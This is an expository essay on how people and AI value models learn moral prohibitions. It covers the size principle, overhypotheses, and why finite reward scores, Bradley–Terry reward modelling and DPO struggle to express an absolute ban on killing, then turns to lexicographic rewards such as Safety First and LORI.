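Partington and colleagues ran such a test on a different kind of scope, which is the set of people a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, were each described as breaking a rule. They judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking it, and whether a visitor from elsewhere was. They then repeated the task with hats.

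Only the size of the group in the video differed between participants. If Glerks make up 20% of the island and the rule applies to everyone, four violators picked at random will all be Glerks once in 625 times. If Glerks make up 80%, this will happen about 41% of the time. Seeing four Glerk violators is therefore strong evidence for a Glerks-only rule on the first island and weak evidence on the second. The odds in the table come from this calculation, and the other two columns show what participants did.

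| Group's share of the island | Odds for the narrow rule | Trials in which participants applied the rule to that group only | Participants' rate of applying it to the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 54% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 45% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 43% | 48% |

People's answers moved in the predicted direction, which a fixed preference for narrow rules can't explain, but they moved much less than the odds did. At odds of 625 to 1, a learner with no initial preference should be almost certain of the narrow rule, yet participants gave the narrow answer in only about half of the trials. Partington and colleagues also found that people inferred rules that apply to everyone more often than the researchers' unbiased statistical model predicted. Participants may have expected rules to apply to everyone, or doubted that the video had picked its examples at random.

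A second study, with 120 children, found that seven- and eight-year-olds adjusted their answers to the size of the group, while five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone regardless of the evidence. This weakens the claim that the size principle explains how young children learn their first moral rules, although the younger children might still use it for other distinctions, such as between doing and allowing.

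Rules can also protect only some people. Partington and colleagues mention the Mbuti, who thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from people in villages. By the size principle, a learner whose examples of wrongful killing all involve victims of one kind has some reason to infer a rule that protects only them. A value model could therefore learn a ban on killing that leaves out people who seldom appear as victims in its training data, even if no rater meant to exclude them.

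### What earlier rules teach about the next one

Ayars and Nichols suggested why a single example is so persuasive. They distinguish act-based rules, which forbid intentionally producing an outcome, from consequence-based rules, which also forbid allowing it. Most rules people learn are act-based, so people may come to expect the next one to be act-based too. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this kind of general expectation an overhypothesis. If you open several bags of marbles and find that each holds a single colour, you will guess the colour of the next bag from one marble.

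Three studies tested whether such expectations can change. In the first, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, then saw a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule prohibited allowing the outcome. In the second, learning three consequence-based rules had more effect than learning one. In the third, participants who had seen examples of laws that hold people responsible even for accidents were more likely to think that a new rule also covered accidents.

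A small calculation shows why three earlier rules should have more effect than one. If a learner starts by treating every possible share of consequence-based rules as equally likely, then after *n* consequence-based rules in a row, the probability that the next rule is also consequence-based is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is 2/3 after one rule (odds of 2 to 1) and 4/5 after three (odds of 4 to 1). As before, one example of the new rule in which somebody causes the outcome doubles the odds that the rule is act-based. A learner who has seen one earlier rule is then undecided, while a learner who has seen three still favours a consequence-based rule by 2 to 1.

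These studies show that other rules can shift adults' expectations, but not that children acquire the usual preference for act-based rules this way. Ayars and Nichols claim only that they might. The preference could instead be innate and still give way to enough contrary evidence.

Developers train a value model on many rules at once, so it may generalize from some rules to others, whichever account of children is right. Safety regulations, for example, often hold people responsible for hazards they failed to remove. A model trained on many such rules might extend a ban on killing to letting people die, even if none of its training examples forbade letting people die. It would then have no basis for treating the switch case as a conflict between a duty not to kill and a weaker duty to help.

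Nichols also tries to explain why people assume that anything no rule forbids is permitted. He thinks they could learn this from how others teach them. If adults teach mostly by listing what is forbidden, a learner can reasonably infer that anything left off the list is allowed. This assumption is convenient in daily life, where nobody could list every harmless act, but it invites avoision by a system that searches for plans.

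### Are real moral rules too complex to learn this way?

Mikhail objects that ribbons and simple invented rules are nothing like the law of homicide. Ordinary people recognise excuses such as duress and honest mistakes of fact, and they accept self-defence as a justification. They also judge whether someone took an unreasonable risk or had a duty to rescue, which requires comparing what the person did with what else he could have done. Experiments on whether a rule covers omissions don't show that anyone could learn all of this from examples.

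He also objects that the statistical account assumes much of what it should explain. The learner in the calculation already had the concepts of causing and allowing, and had narrowed the possibilities to two rules. But the narrowest rule that fits five examples forbids only those five kinds of case. By the size principle, the examples favour that rule over "do not cause X" by another 32 to 1. A sensible learner rejects it because a list of cases with no general principle behind it is a strange rule, but that judgement has to come from something other than the size principle. A value model that made the equivalent mistake would memorise the training cases without learning a rule that extends to new ones.

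Language models may have an advantage here because, before they see any moral ratings, they learn from enormous amounts of text that often discusses causes, intentions and excuses. So a model might already have the concepts that Mikhail says the statistical account leaves unexplained, though it might not prefer the rules that people find natural. May suggests using artificial intelligence to test Nichols's account. If AI systems did not learn moral rules under the conditions children are in, that might count as evidence against the account.

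May's own objection is that many everyday rules are wide. People wrong each other by failing to pay debts, answer emails or remember birthdays. He doesn't think this refutes Nichols, since examples of wrongful omissions can teach a wide rule, but a full theory has to explain both wide and narrow rules.

### Learning a rule without asking what it is for

Baron raises a different objection, that moral rules should not be arbitrary. On the blog Judgment Misguided, he accepts that the participants' reasoning makes perfect sense for arbitrary rules, and even for laws. But he thinks we can ask what a moral rule is for and change it where it fails to serve that purpose, as legislators do when they close a loophole. A rule that gives the vote only to men fails this test, because it is hard to think of a purpose for voting rights that applies to men and not to women. Baron doubts that most rules that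 forbid doing harm but permit allowing it would pass.

This doesn't count against Nichols's description of how people learn, because a learner can correctly identify a community's rule even if the rule is bad. May reports that Nichols also has an answer on the merits, which is that rules about acts serve human aims better because they are easier to follow and enforce. That gives such rules a purpose, which applies more clearly to doing harm than to allowing it.

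The disagreement matters in practice for anyone training a value model. A model trained to infer the purpose of the rule against killing might infer that the purpose is to keep people alive. It would then treat killing and letting die alike, and would probably recommend pushing the man off the footbridge. If it inferred that the purpose was to protect each person from being used by others, it would recommend against pushing him. The examples alone may not be enough to show which purpose is right, so a learner that reasons about purposes needs more guidance than one that copies the pattern.

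### How the examples were chosen

The 32 to 1 calculation depends on the speaker picking examples at random from everything the rule forbids. Suppose instead that a researcher writes five stories in which somebody causes harm, and asks a rater whether each act is forbidden. The rater will answer yes under either the narrow rule or the wide one, so her five answers favour neither, although the stories and verdicts are the same as before. The researcher chose the stories, so the absence of any about allowing harm is not evidence about the rater's morality.

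Most paid ratings are of this second kind, because developers choose the cases and raters only label them. Such labels do not statistically favour the narrow rule, so how a value model fitted to them extends them to cases of allowing harm depends on its design and earlier training. Developers can avoid the problem by also collecting verdicts on cases of allowing harm, as Fränken and colleagues did for mild harms.

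Scraped text comes closer to the random examples that the principle needs, since writers choose which wrongs to describe. But they also consider what makes a good story. A murder makes a better story than a failure to send money to a famine, even for a writer who thinks both are wrong. Suppose that people who accept the wide rule still write about causing harm 90% of the time. Five examples of causing harm then favour the narrow rule by only (1/0.9)⁵, or about 1.7 to 1. Repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A learner who counts five copies of one report as five independent examples will be far too confident.

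Children face a version of the same problem. A parent who shouts "don't!" is usually reacting to something the child has just done, and small children have few chances to let serious harm happen. So the lack of corrections for allowing harm may result more from children's circumstances than from what the rule permits. The size principle would still lead children to the distinction adults draw between doing and allowing harm, but the inference would be less rational than the calculation suggests.

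### Learning from rewards and results

People also learn from what happens after they act. In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each used this kind of learning to explain the trolley verdicts. They drew on research on reinforcement learning, in which a learner adjusts its behaviour to rewards and punishments. Such a learner can predict the results of each option and compare them, or it can attach a value directly to a kind of act, based on how it turned out in the past, and consult that value without predicting anything. Pushing people has usually led to distress and punishment, while throwing switches has no such history, so people are averse to pushing someone even when the push would save lives.

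In the simplest version, the learner updates the value of an act after each experience:

new value = old value + rate × (outcome − old value)

If an act's value starts at 0, each punishment is worth −10 and the learning rate is 0.5, the value falls to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75. It approaches −10 but never goes below it, so the learned aversion is always finite. If the learner decides by this aversion alone, it will look like an absolute prohibition, because the number of people on the track doesn't affect the decision. If the learner adds the aversion to a prediction of the results, it becomes an adjustable penalty. Evidence that approval rises with the number of people saved suggests that most adults don't rely on the aversion alone.

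The scope of such an aversion depends on which acts the learner groups together. A child punished for pushing may feel the same reluctance about shoving someone with a pole, but none about pressing a button that opens a trapdoor. The child would then have learned a rule against physical force, which matches the rule against using people as a means in the footbridge case but not in the loop case.

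Nichols doubts that people infer most of their rules from examples. Parents can tell a child what is forbidden, and he says only "a sadistic parent" would rely on punishment instead. May agrees but thinks people need both instruction and examples. Parents tell children not to lie but rarely list the exceptions. Over time, children notice that nobody punishes white lies and that hearing one doesn't hurt much.

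Experience can also change how much people trust rules in general. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) gave participants a series of dilemmas in which a moral rule recommended one option and weighing the good and bad consequences recommended the other. Participants saw the outcome of each choice, and they shifted towards whichever way of deciding had led to better results. So a person's willingness to break a rule depends partly on the outcomes she has seen, which in this experiment were chosen by the researchers. An AI system that developers reward for good results might shift in the same way if breaking rules usually led to better results in training.

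### Where the exceptions come from

The size principle and overhypotheses concern which acts a rule covers. The experiments asked participants whether an act was against the rule, which a person can answer without a view on what would justify breaking it. For example, many of Nichols and Mallon's participants thought the push broke a rule but was not wrong.

The size principle favours the narrower of two rules that fit the same examples. If it were extended to how strict a rule is, it would favour a ban on killing with an exception for saving a thousand lives over an absolute ban, which forbids more killings. Examples of ordinary murder fit both rules. Killings that would save a thousand people are extremely rare, so their absence from a handful of examples is very weak evidence for the exception. If they made up one killing in a thousand, five murders would favour the rule with the exception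 by about 1.005 to 1. After 5,000 independent examples, the odds would reach about 150 to 1. A learner that applied the principle consistently to a large body of text could therefore become confident in an exception that nobody had stated, unless the text also contained killings that people condemned despite their enormous benefits.

Of these accounts, only learning from results gives a learner a clear way to discover exceptions to a rule, such as white lies. But hardly anyone has killed one person to save others and then learned from the outcome. People must get their sense of the exceptions for killing from stories, laws and argument, or from how they weigh other harms. A value model has to get it from what people write and how they rate imaginary cases.

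## Can a single score for each act express a prohibition?

A single score can express a ban on killing if an agent knows for certain what each act will lead to. It can't express a ban on every risk of killing if the agent averages scores over the possible results, because some risk will then be worth taking for a large enough gain. Reward models also usually fall short of a prohibition because the standard training method, as developers use it, turns people's refusals into a finite penalty. The size of that penalty depends on the developers' settings as well as on what people think about killing.

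### What a single number assumes about risk

An AI system rarely knows exactly what an act will lead to. The usual approach is to give each possible outcome a score, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and add up the results to get the act's expected score. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit this approach. They considered lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out their four axioms:

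- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she mixes A and B with the same third lottery in the same proportions, she ranks the mixtures as she ranks A and B.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, there is some probability α at which a gamble with chance α of A and chance 1 − α of C is exactly as good as B.

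By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The numbers are unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

Continuity is the axiom that causes trouble for prohibitions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes it as requiring a break-even point, which the usual proof of the theorem uses to assign scores. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows, we can score the best outcome 1 and the worst 0. Continuity guarantees that any outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between those two, and the outcome's score is the chance of getting the best outcome in that gamble.

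Suppose an agent faces three possible outcomes. In the best, she rescues a thousand people and kills nobody. In the middle one, she neither rescues nor kills anyone. In the worst, she kills an innocent person and rescues nobody. The best outcome scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If she would accept up to a 1% risk of killing for the chance to rescue the thousand, the middle outcome scores 0.99. The killing then lowers the score by 0.99 and the rescue raises it by 0.01, so the killing is 99 times as bad as the rescue is good. If she would accept a risk of only one in a million, that ratio is almost a million.

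Now suppose she would refuse the gamble at any risk at all. Then no score for the middle outcome fits her preferences. If it scored below 1, she would have to accept the gamble at some small risk. If it scored exactly 1, rescuing a thousand people would be no better than rescuing nobody, but she prefers the rescue when it carries no risk.

The theorem also holds in the other direction. An AI system that maximises the expected value of a finite score satisfies continuity, whatever its developers intended. If it scores a rescue above doing nothing, it will accept some risk of killing someone to carry out the rescue.

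### An outcome that nothing can offset

Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences satisfy the other three axioms, but not continuity, can still choose by expected scores. Each score is a list of numbers, and she compares lists lexicographically, which means she prefers the one with the larger number at the first place where they differ. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, a finite list is enough. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described the case where each list has one number.

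Many moral theorists accept at least one ranking of this kind. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* gives the example of choosing between saving a life and sparing any number of people a mild headache. If we should always save the life, headaches can matter only when the options save the same number of lives.

We can't always combine two such numbers into one score that keeps the same ranking. Suppose a plan's risk of killing someone and its benefit can each take any value from 0 to 1, and we rank plans by lower risk first, using benefit only to break ties. A single score would have to give each level of risk its own stretch of the number line, with room for every benefit and no overlap with other stretches. Each stretch would then contain a fraction that no other stretch contains. But we can put all fractions in an endless numbered list, and no such list can include every number between 0 and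 1, so there are too many levels of risk for each to have its own stretch.

Hausner's theorem doesn't tell us how many numbers an agent needs. Shakerinava and colleagues found a simple condition under which two are enough. They pick out one critically unsafe outcome, o†, and call every outcome that is not equally bad safe. Their "Safety First" axiom states that for any lotteries *p* and *q* over safe outcomes, and any probability ε above zero,

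ε*o*† + (1 − ε)*p* ≺ *q*

The symbol ≺ means "is worse than". The agent prefers any safe option to a gamble that could lead to the unsafe outcome, however small the chance of that outcome and however good the rest of the gamble.

This breaks continuity. Let *p* be a safe rescue and *q* the safe choice of doing nothing, which is worse than *p* but better than o†. Continuity requires some gamble between *p* and o† to be exactly as good as *q*. None is, because any gamble with a chance of o† is worse than *q*, and a gamble without that chance is just *p*, which is better than *q*.

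If the other axioms hold, and continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, each outcome needs two numbers. A safe outcome gets (0, *u*), where *u* is its ordinary score, and the unsafe one gets (−1, 0). The average of the first number over a plan's possible outcomes is minus the chance of the unsafe one. The table uses made-up plans in which the unsafe outcome is killing someone and *u* is the number of people saved.

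| Plan | Chance of killing someone | People saved if nobody is killed | Pair of expected scores | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Small safe rescue | 0 | 5 | (0, 5) | 1 |
| Huge risky rescue | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | (−0.001, 999,000) | 3 |
| Small risky rescue | 0.1% | 10 | (−0.001, 9.99) | 4 |

The huge rescue ranks below doing nothing because it carries a 0.1% risk, but above the other plan with the same risk because its benefit is larger.

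Safety First gives a rule the greatest possible stringency, but it is crude when applied to killing because it treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad. Foot's tram driver will kill someone whichever way he steers, so both tracks get (−1, 0), and under this rule he has no reason to prefer killing one person to killing five. We could fix this by using the first number to count the people killed, which goes beyond Safety First but still fits Hausner's theorem. We would then have to decide which killers to include, because if we counted killings by anyone, the rule would require Foot's judge to frame the innocent man.

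Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where people refuse all trade-offs, which may be uncommon. They also accept that a single reward may suffice for a specific task in a known setting.

### A finite score that never accepts a certain killing

A single score can express a prohibition on killing if the results of every act are certain. Suppose the value of the lives an act saves can approach 1 but never exceed it, and killing someone subtracts 2 from the score. Then no number of lives saved can justify a certain killing, even though every value is finite.

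For example, suppose saving *n* people adds *n*/(*n* + 100) to an act's score, and an act is acceptable when its expected score is above zero. The table compares an act that is certain to kill someone, which lowers the expected score by 2, with an act that has a 40% chance of killing someone, which lowers it by 0.8. Both acts are certain to save the *n* people.

| People saved | Value of saving them | Score if the act certainly kills someone | Score at a 40% risk of killing someone |
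|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | −1.95 | −0.75 |
| 100 | 0.50 | −1.50 | −0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | −1.09 | +0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | −1.00 | +0.20 |

A tester who tried only cases where someone was certain to be killed would find that the system prohibited killing absolutely, however many people it would save. But the system would accept a 40% risk of killing someone whenever taking that risk could save more than 400 people. If it took ten such independent risks, the chance that it killed at least one person would be over 99%.

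A larger penalty lowers the highest risk the system will take, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. With a penalty of 2, the system always refuses a risk of 50% or more. With a penalty of 1,000 the limit is 0.1%, and with a penalty of a million it is one in a million.

Capping the value of lives also distorts choices that involve no killing. Under this formula, saving 1,000 people for certain is worth 0.909, while a 90% chance of saving a million is worth 0.900. The system would choose to save the thousand, although most people would probably take the chance to save a million.

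Another way round the theorem is to score whole acts instead of outcomes. A value model could take a plan as input, including its risks, and give a low score to every plan with any chance of killing someone. A system that picked the highest-scoring plan, without averaging anything, would follow an absolute ban on such risks. But the model would have to treat a risk of one in a billion as completely different from no risk, and the system would reject almost everything a person might do.

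### Should a prohibition cover tiny risks?

Philosophers face this problem whether or not they use scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that principles designed for certain outcomes, such as never killing an innocent person, are often hard to extend to actions with a minuscule risk of killing one. Driving an ambulance to a patient carries a tiny risk of hitting a pedestrian. An agent who followed Safety First would not drive it, since letting the patient die isn't killing him. The public doesn't seem to want this. In Ryazanov's missile study, 92% accepted a 1% chance of killing 100 people to save five.

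One proposal is to ignore any risk below some level, such as one in a million. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that this has serious drawbacks. An agent who follows the proposal treats all risks below that level alike, even if one is much smaller than another. Her choices also depend on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose she has a 1.5 in a million chance of hitting and killing a pedestrian, which is too high to ignore. If she considers a death on a wet road and a death on a dry road separately, each might have a chance of 0.75 in a million, and she would ignore both.

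Ignored risks can also add up. If an AI system makes a million decisions, each with an independent one in two million chance of killing somebody, it has about a 39% chance of killing at least one person.

So a value model that accepts some risk of killing isn't necessarily faulty. An absolutist can still object that the risk it accepts grows with the benefit. She might accept a one in a million risk of killing a pedestrian for an ordinary ambulance journey but refuse a 40% risk whatever was at stake. A single score can come close to her view if the benefit is bounded and the penalty for killing is large enough. It can't if the benefit is unbounded, because saving some number of lives will always justify the 40% risk, and saving a larger number will justify a certain killing.

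### How comparisons become a reward

Reward models get their numbers from comparisons between responses, not from preferences about gambles. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, which relies on a statistical formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If response A has score *r*ₐ and response B has score *r*ᵦ, the probability that a person prefers A is

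P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)))

With equal scores, the probability is 50%. It approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The reward model learns its scores by reducing a loss, which for each comparison is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one)))

The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that minimising this loss is logistic regression on the differences between scores. It calls a reward model a proxy, not an absolute measuring device.

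*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) treats the probability in the formula as the share of people who prefer A, so the randomness comes from which person the developers ask. It can also reflect one person's inconsistency, according to *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022). If the probability is a share of people, the gap between two scores measures how widely people agree. A gap of 1.4 means that 80% prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 4.6 means that 99% do.

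The share of raters who object to something doesn't measure how serious they think it is. Suppose that 99% of raters prefer a polite answer to a rude one, while 80% prefer an answer that advises against a killing to one that recommends it. Rudeness then lowers an answer's score by 4.6 points, and recommending the killing lowers it by 1.4. If these penalties add up, an AI system trained on the scores will politely recommend the killing rather than rudely advise against it. Every rater may think that the killing matters far more than the manners, but the comparisons contain no evidence of this unless the developers also ask people to choose between those two answers.

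The model has no score that means "forbidden". Adding the same constant to all scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of −50 has no meaning by itself. If every available response recommends killing someone, one of them still gets the highest score, and nothing in the scores indicates that the system should reject them all.

The choice of pairs matters too. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse refusals and miss subtler distinctions. For example, pairs that set a murder plan against a harmless answer would teach the model to score murder plans low, but not how many lives saved, if any, would justify a killing.

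### When everyone refuses

If every rater prefers refusing to kill over killing, the Bradley–Terry formula can match that 100% share only with an infinite gap between the two scores, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out. With any finite gap, the formula predicts that a few people will choose killing, so widening the gap always lowers the loss a little further.

An infinite penalty for killing does not show that the raters hold an absolute prohibition. Everybody would refuse to kill a person to save a hat, so the best-fitting gap between the scores for killing and refusing is infinite, but we can't infer from this what they would do to save a million lives. The best-fitting gap between a correct sum and an incorrect one is also infinite, because everybody prefers the correct one.

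Unanimity is also easy to get by chance. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that a preference that 80% of people share can look unanimous in a small sample. Three randomly chosen raters would be unanimous about half the time.

In practice, reward models' scores stay finite. Developers usually train on each comparison only once, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which limits how far the scores can grow. They also use regularisation, which adds a term to the loss that increases with the size of the parameters or scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider regularisation crucial because a system trained on infinite rewards drifts too far from its starting model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also treats runaway preference probabilities as a failure, and proposes a training objective that guarantees a finite best fit.

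A simplified calculation shows how regularisation sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that *n* people all refuse to kill one person to save one other, and the reward model has a single parameter *w*, the lead of refusing over killing. With a standard form of regularisation, training minimises

*n* · ln(1 + e^(−*w*)) + *w*²/2

The first part shrinks as *w* grows, and the second part increases. They balance when *w*(1 + e^*w*) = *n*. The penalty is then about 5.2 for *n* = 1,000 and about 11.4 for *n* = 1,000,000.

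To express these penalties in lives, suppose the model has learned from other comparisons to add to an act's score the natural logarithm of the number of people it saves. Saving one person then adds nothing, since ln 1 = 0, and saving more people adds more.

| Unanimous refusals | Fitted penalty | Predicted share who would choose to kill | Number saved at which the model switches to killing |
|---|---|---|---|
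| 10 | 1.6 | 16% | about 5 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 0.5% | about 190 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.4 | 0.001% | about 88,000 |

All the raters in this example gave the same answer to the same question, and none of them mentioned saving 190 people or 88,000. The limit comes from the number of raters, the strength of the regularisation, and the assumed value of saving more people. If each life beyond the first added 0.01 points, instead of the total value growing logarithmically, the model would switch at about 525 people with a thousand refusals and about 1,140 with a million.

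A larger dataset doesn't always produce a larger penalty, because many training programs average the loss over the comparisons instead of adding it up. The number of refusals then has no effect, and the penalty depends only on a regularisation setting. If the developers multiply the term *w*²/2 by 0.001, the penalty is 5.2, and if they multiply it by 0.000001, it is 11.4. The model has therefore learned a penalty that developers can tune without collecting another judgement.

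When developers train the AI system on these scores, they reward it for high scores but penalise it for moving away from the model they started with. A setting called β controls the strength of this penalty, and a smaller β lets the system move further. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that, ideally, this training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales the probabilities to total 1. If the system was equally likely to refuse and to recommend the killing at the start, a score gap of 5.2 and a β of 1 leave it recommending the killing about once in 190 answers. A larger gap or a smaller β makes this rarer, but no finite gap makes it impossible.

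Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, making chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Fisch and colleagues found that the rewards implied by this training tend towards infinity. They analysed a simple case in which each response appears in only one comparison and the model can set each response's probability separately. The best fit in that case gives every rejected response a probability of zero. DPO's β setting is meant to keep the model close to its starting point, but it only slows this process and doesn't change the result.

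This would give developers the absolute prohibition that a reward model lacks, but it would cover only the examples in the dataset. Fisch and colleagues also show that the best fit can move nearly all of the probability to responses that never appeared in training. A model could therefore stop producing every killing plan that the raters rejected and start producing a new one. Real language models, however, use the same parameters for many responses, so rejecting one plan usually affects similar plans too. How far that effect reaches depends on what the model has learned to treat as similar.

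### When people disagree

People rarely refuse unanimously once more lives are at stake. In Ryazanov's first study of Harry's plan, 48% approved when it saved two people for each person killed, and 80% approved when it saved 100. A developer who wants to know how many would approve if it saved a million has to choose a curve to extrapolate from those figures.

The Bradley–Terry formula suggests a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts near 0% and ends near 100%. If the lead of killing over refusing grows with the logarithm of the ratio *R*, the curve that passes through both figures is

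share who approve = 1 / (1 + e^(0.34 − 0.375 ln *R*))

The model predicts 50% approval at a ratio of about 2.5 and 99% at a million. But if a fifth of people never approve of the killing and everyone else approves by the time the ratio reaches 100, approval stays at 80% from there on, however many lives are at stake.

| People saved per person killed | Logistic curve | If a fifth never approve |
|---|---|---|
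| 2 | 48% | 48% |
| 100 | 80% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 80% |

Both accounts match the two observed figures exactly, so we can't use those figures to tell which is right. The developer's choice of curve determines which account the model adopts. A logistic curve of this kind must approach 100% approval as the ratio grows, so it can't represent people who never approve, even if everyone who objects at a ratio of 100 would object at any ratio.

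Sampling error is a smaller problem. The 80% figure has a confidence interval of 62% to 91%. If we keep the 48% figure fixed and draw a new logistic curve through each end of that interval, predicted approval at a million ranges from 86% to nearly 100%. Both curves still imply that the remaining objectors would approve at some higher number.

There is some evidence that a minority would object however many lives were saved. When the footbridge push would save billions, 24% of Nichols and Mallon's participants still called it wrong, whereas the logistic curve predicts that fewer than one person in a thousand would object at a ratio of a billion to one. Nichols and Mallon used a different story and question from Ryazanov's, so the comparison is only suggestive, but their result fits a plateau much better than a curve that rises to 100%.

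The choice of curve may not change what an AI system does in a simple case. A system that picks the higher-scoring option will kill one person to save a million on either curve, because 80% is already a majority. On the logistic curve, it will also kill one to save three every time, even though 48% of people would object.

The choice of curve matters more when the killing comes with something else that people dislike. With a million lives at stake, killing scores 4.8 points higher than refusing on the logistic curve, but only 1.4 points higher if approval stops at 80%. If the plan also requires a serious deception, for which the model subtracts 2 points, the system would carry out the plan in the first case and refuse in the second.

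A neural network can learn more complicated curves than this one, including one that levels off, if its training data contain judgements at very high ratios. Without such judgements, its output at a ratio of a million depends on its design and on what it learned from other text.

### Separating the score from the data and the fitting

If developers could ask everyone about every kill-save ratio and fit the answers perfectly, they would no longer have to use the shape of the curve to guess what people would say about a million lives, where data is missing. They would also know whether unanimous refusals continue as the stakes rise. The arbitrary penalties of 5.2 and 11.4 would disappear too, because they come from regularisation. But developers can't remove regularisation when they have only limited samples, because a few raters who happened to agree would then produce an unlimited penalty.

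Two failures would remain because the system uses a single score. First, a score fitted to everyone's answers combines answers from people who would never kill with answers from people who would, and a system that maximises it follows the majority. Asking more people would only give a more accurate estimate of the minority's size. Second, even if everybody held the same absolute prohibition, a system that maximises the expected value of a finite score would accept a small enough risk of killing for any benefit. Someone who rejects all such risks could not correct this by changing the numbers. Representing that person's view requires at least two scores ranked by priority, which methods such as the one Hüyük and colleagues propose can learn from comparisons.

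## Can the prohibition be learned as a separate constraint?

A model can learn to score harm separately from benefit, and a system that gives the harm score strict priority will reject an action that is certain to kill, whatever the benefit. But almost every action carries some risk of killing someone, so the system also needs a limit on how much risk it may take, which a developer sets in most designs. Separating the scores therefore replaces one tunable quantity, the size of the penalty for harm, with another, the amount of risk or harm allowed.

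### Learning which consideration comes first

Hüyük and colleagues call their method LORI, for lexicographically-ordered reward inference. It fits two or more reward functions to people's comparisons and puts them in order, so that the second matters only when two options are nearly tied on the first. For options A and B and a reward *r*, the formula is

P(A clearly better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*r*(A) − *r*(B) − ε)))

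This is the Bradley–Terry formula with two extra numbers. The tolerance ε is the lead A needs before people are more likely than not to treat it as clearly better, and α sets how consistently they do so. Swapping A and B gives the probability that B is clearly better, and the remainder is the probability of a near-tie. With two rewards,

P(A over B) = P(A clearly better on the first) + P(near-tie on the first) × P(A clearly better on the second)

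Training adjusts the reward functions and tolerances until the formula makes the observed comparisons as likely as possible. The order of the rewards also comes from the data. The designer chooses how many rewards there are and what kind of function each can be.

Unlike the logistic curve, this formula can represent people who never approve of a killing. Suppose the first reward concerns killing and the second concerns lives saved. If refusing to kill scores 1 higher on the first reward, and ε is 2.39 and α is 1, there is a 20% chance that refusing counts as clearly better. The number of lives saved matters only when the options nearly tie on the first reward, so approval of the killing never exceeds 80%.

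A system that acts on these rewards still overrides the minority. If it treats any lead smaller than ε as a tie, it would ignore the killing in this example and choose by the number of lives saved. If 60% of people never approved, the lead would be larger than ε and the system would never kill. A small shift in opinion around 50% could therefore move the system from no prohibition to an absolute one.

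Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated doctors' first aim was to keep a patient's average white blood cell count above a safe level, and their second was to shrink the tumour. LORI learned from 1,000 comparisons. It predicted new ones with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for a method with a single reward, though LORI's margin of error was 2.7 points. The researchers had generated the comparisons with LORI's own formula, so the test couldn't show whether real doctors rank their aims this way.

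Hüyük and colleagues then applied LORI to real decisions about which American patients received donated livers in 2019. They described each patient by need (how soon the patient would die without a transplant) and benefit (how many extra days a transplant would give). With a single reward, about 1.6 days of greater benefit could offset each day of greater need. LORI put need first, and they report that no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. This fits the American practice of offering livers to the sickest patients first.

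Their fitted weights are slightly less strict than that. The first reward gives a day of need a weight of 0.0139 and a day of benefit a weight of 0.0001. If one patient's need is greater by 100 days, about 5,000 extra days of benefit for another patient would bring the two within the tolerance, and the choice would then depend on benefit. The 5,000 figure is rough because the weights are rounded, but the weight on benefit isn't zero. So in this case, a method designed to find strict priorities learned a trade-off that heavily favours need. To rule that out, the designer would have to keep benefit out of the first reward.

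Hüyük and colleagues show that the tolerance can also make preferences circular. Suppose a system ignores differences of up to one percentage point in the risk of killing someone. Plan A carries no risk and saves 10 people, plan B carries a 0.6% risk and saves 100, and plan C carries a 1.2% risk and saves 1,000. The system prefers B to A and C to B, but it prefers A to C. If it compared each new plan only with the last one it had accepted, it could move to higher and higher risks in small steps.

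### A price on harm that training adjusts

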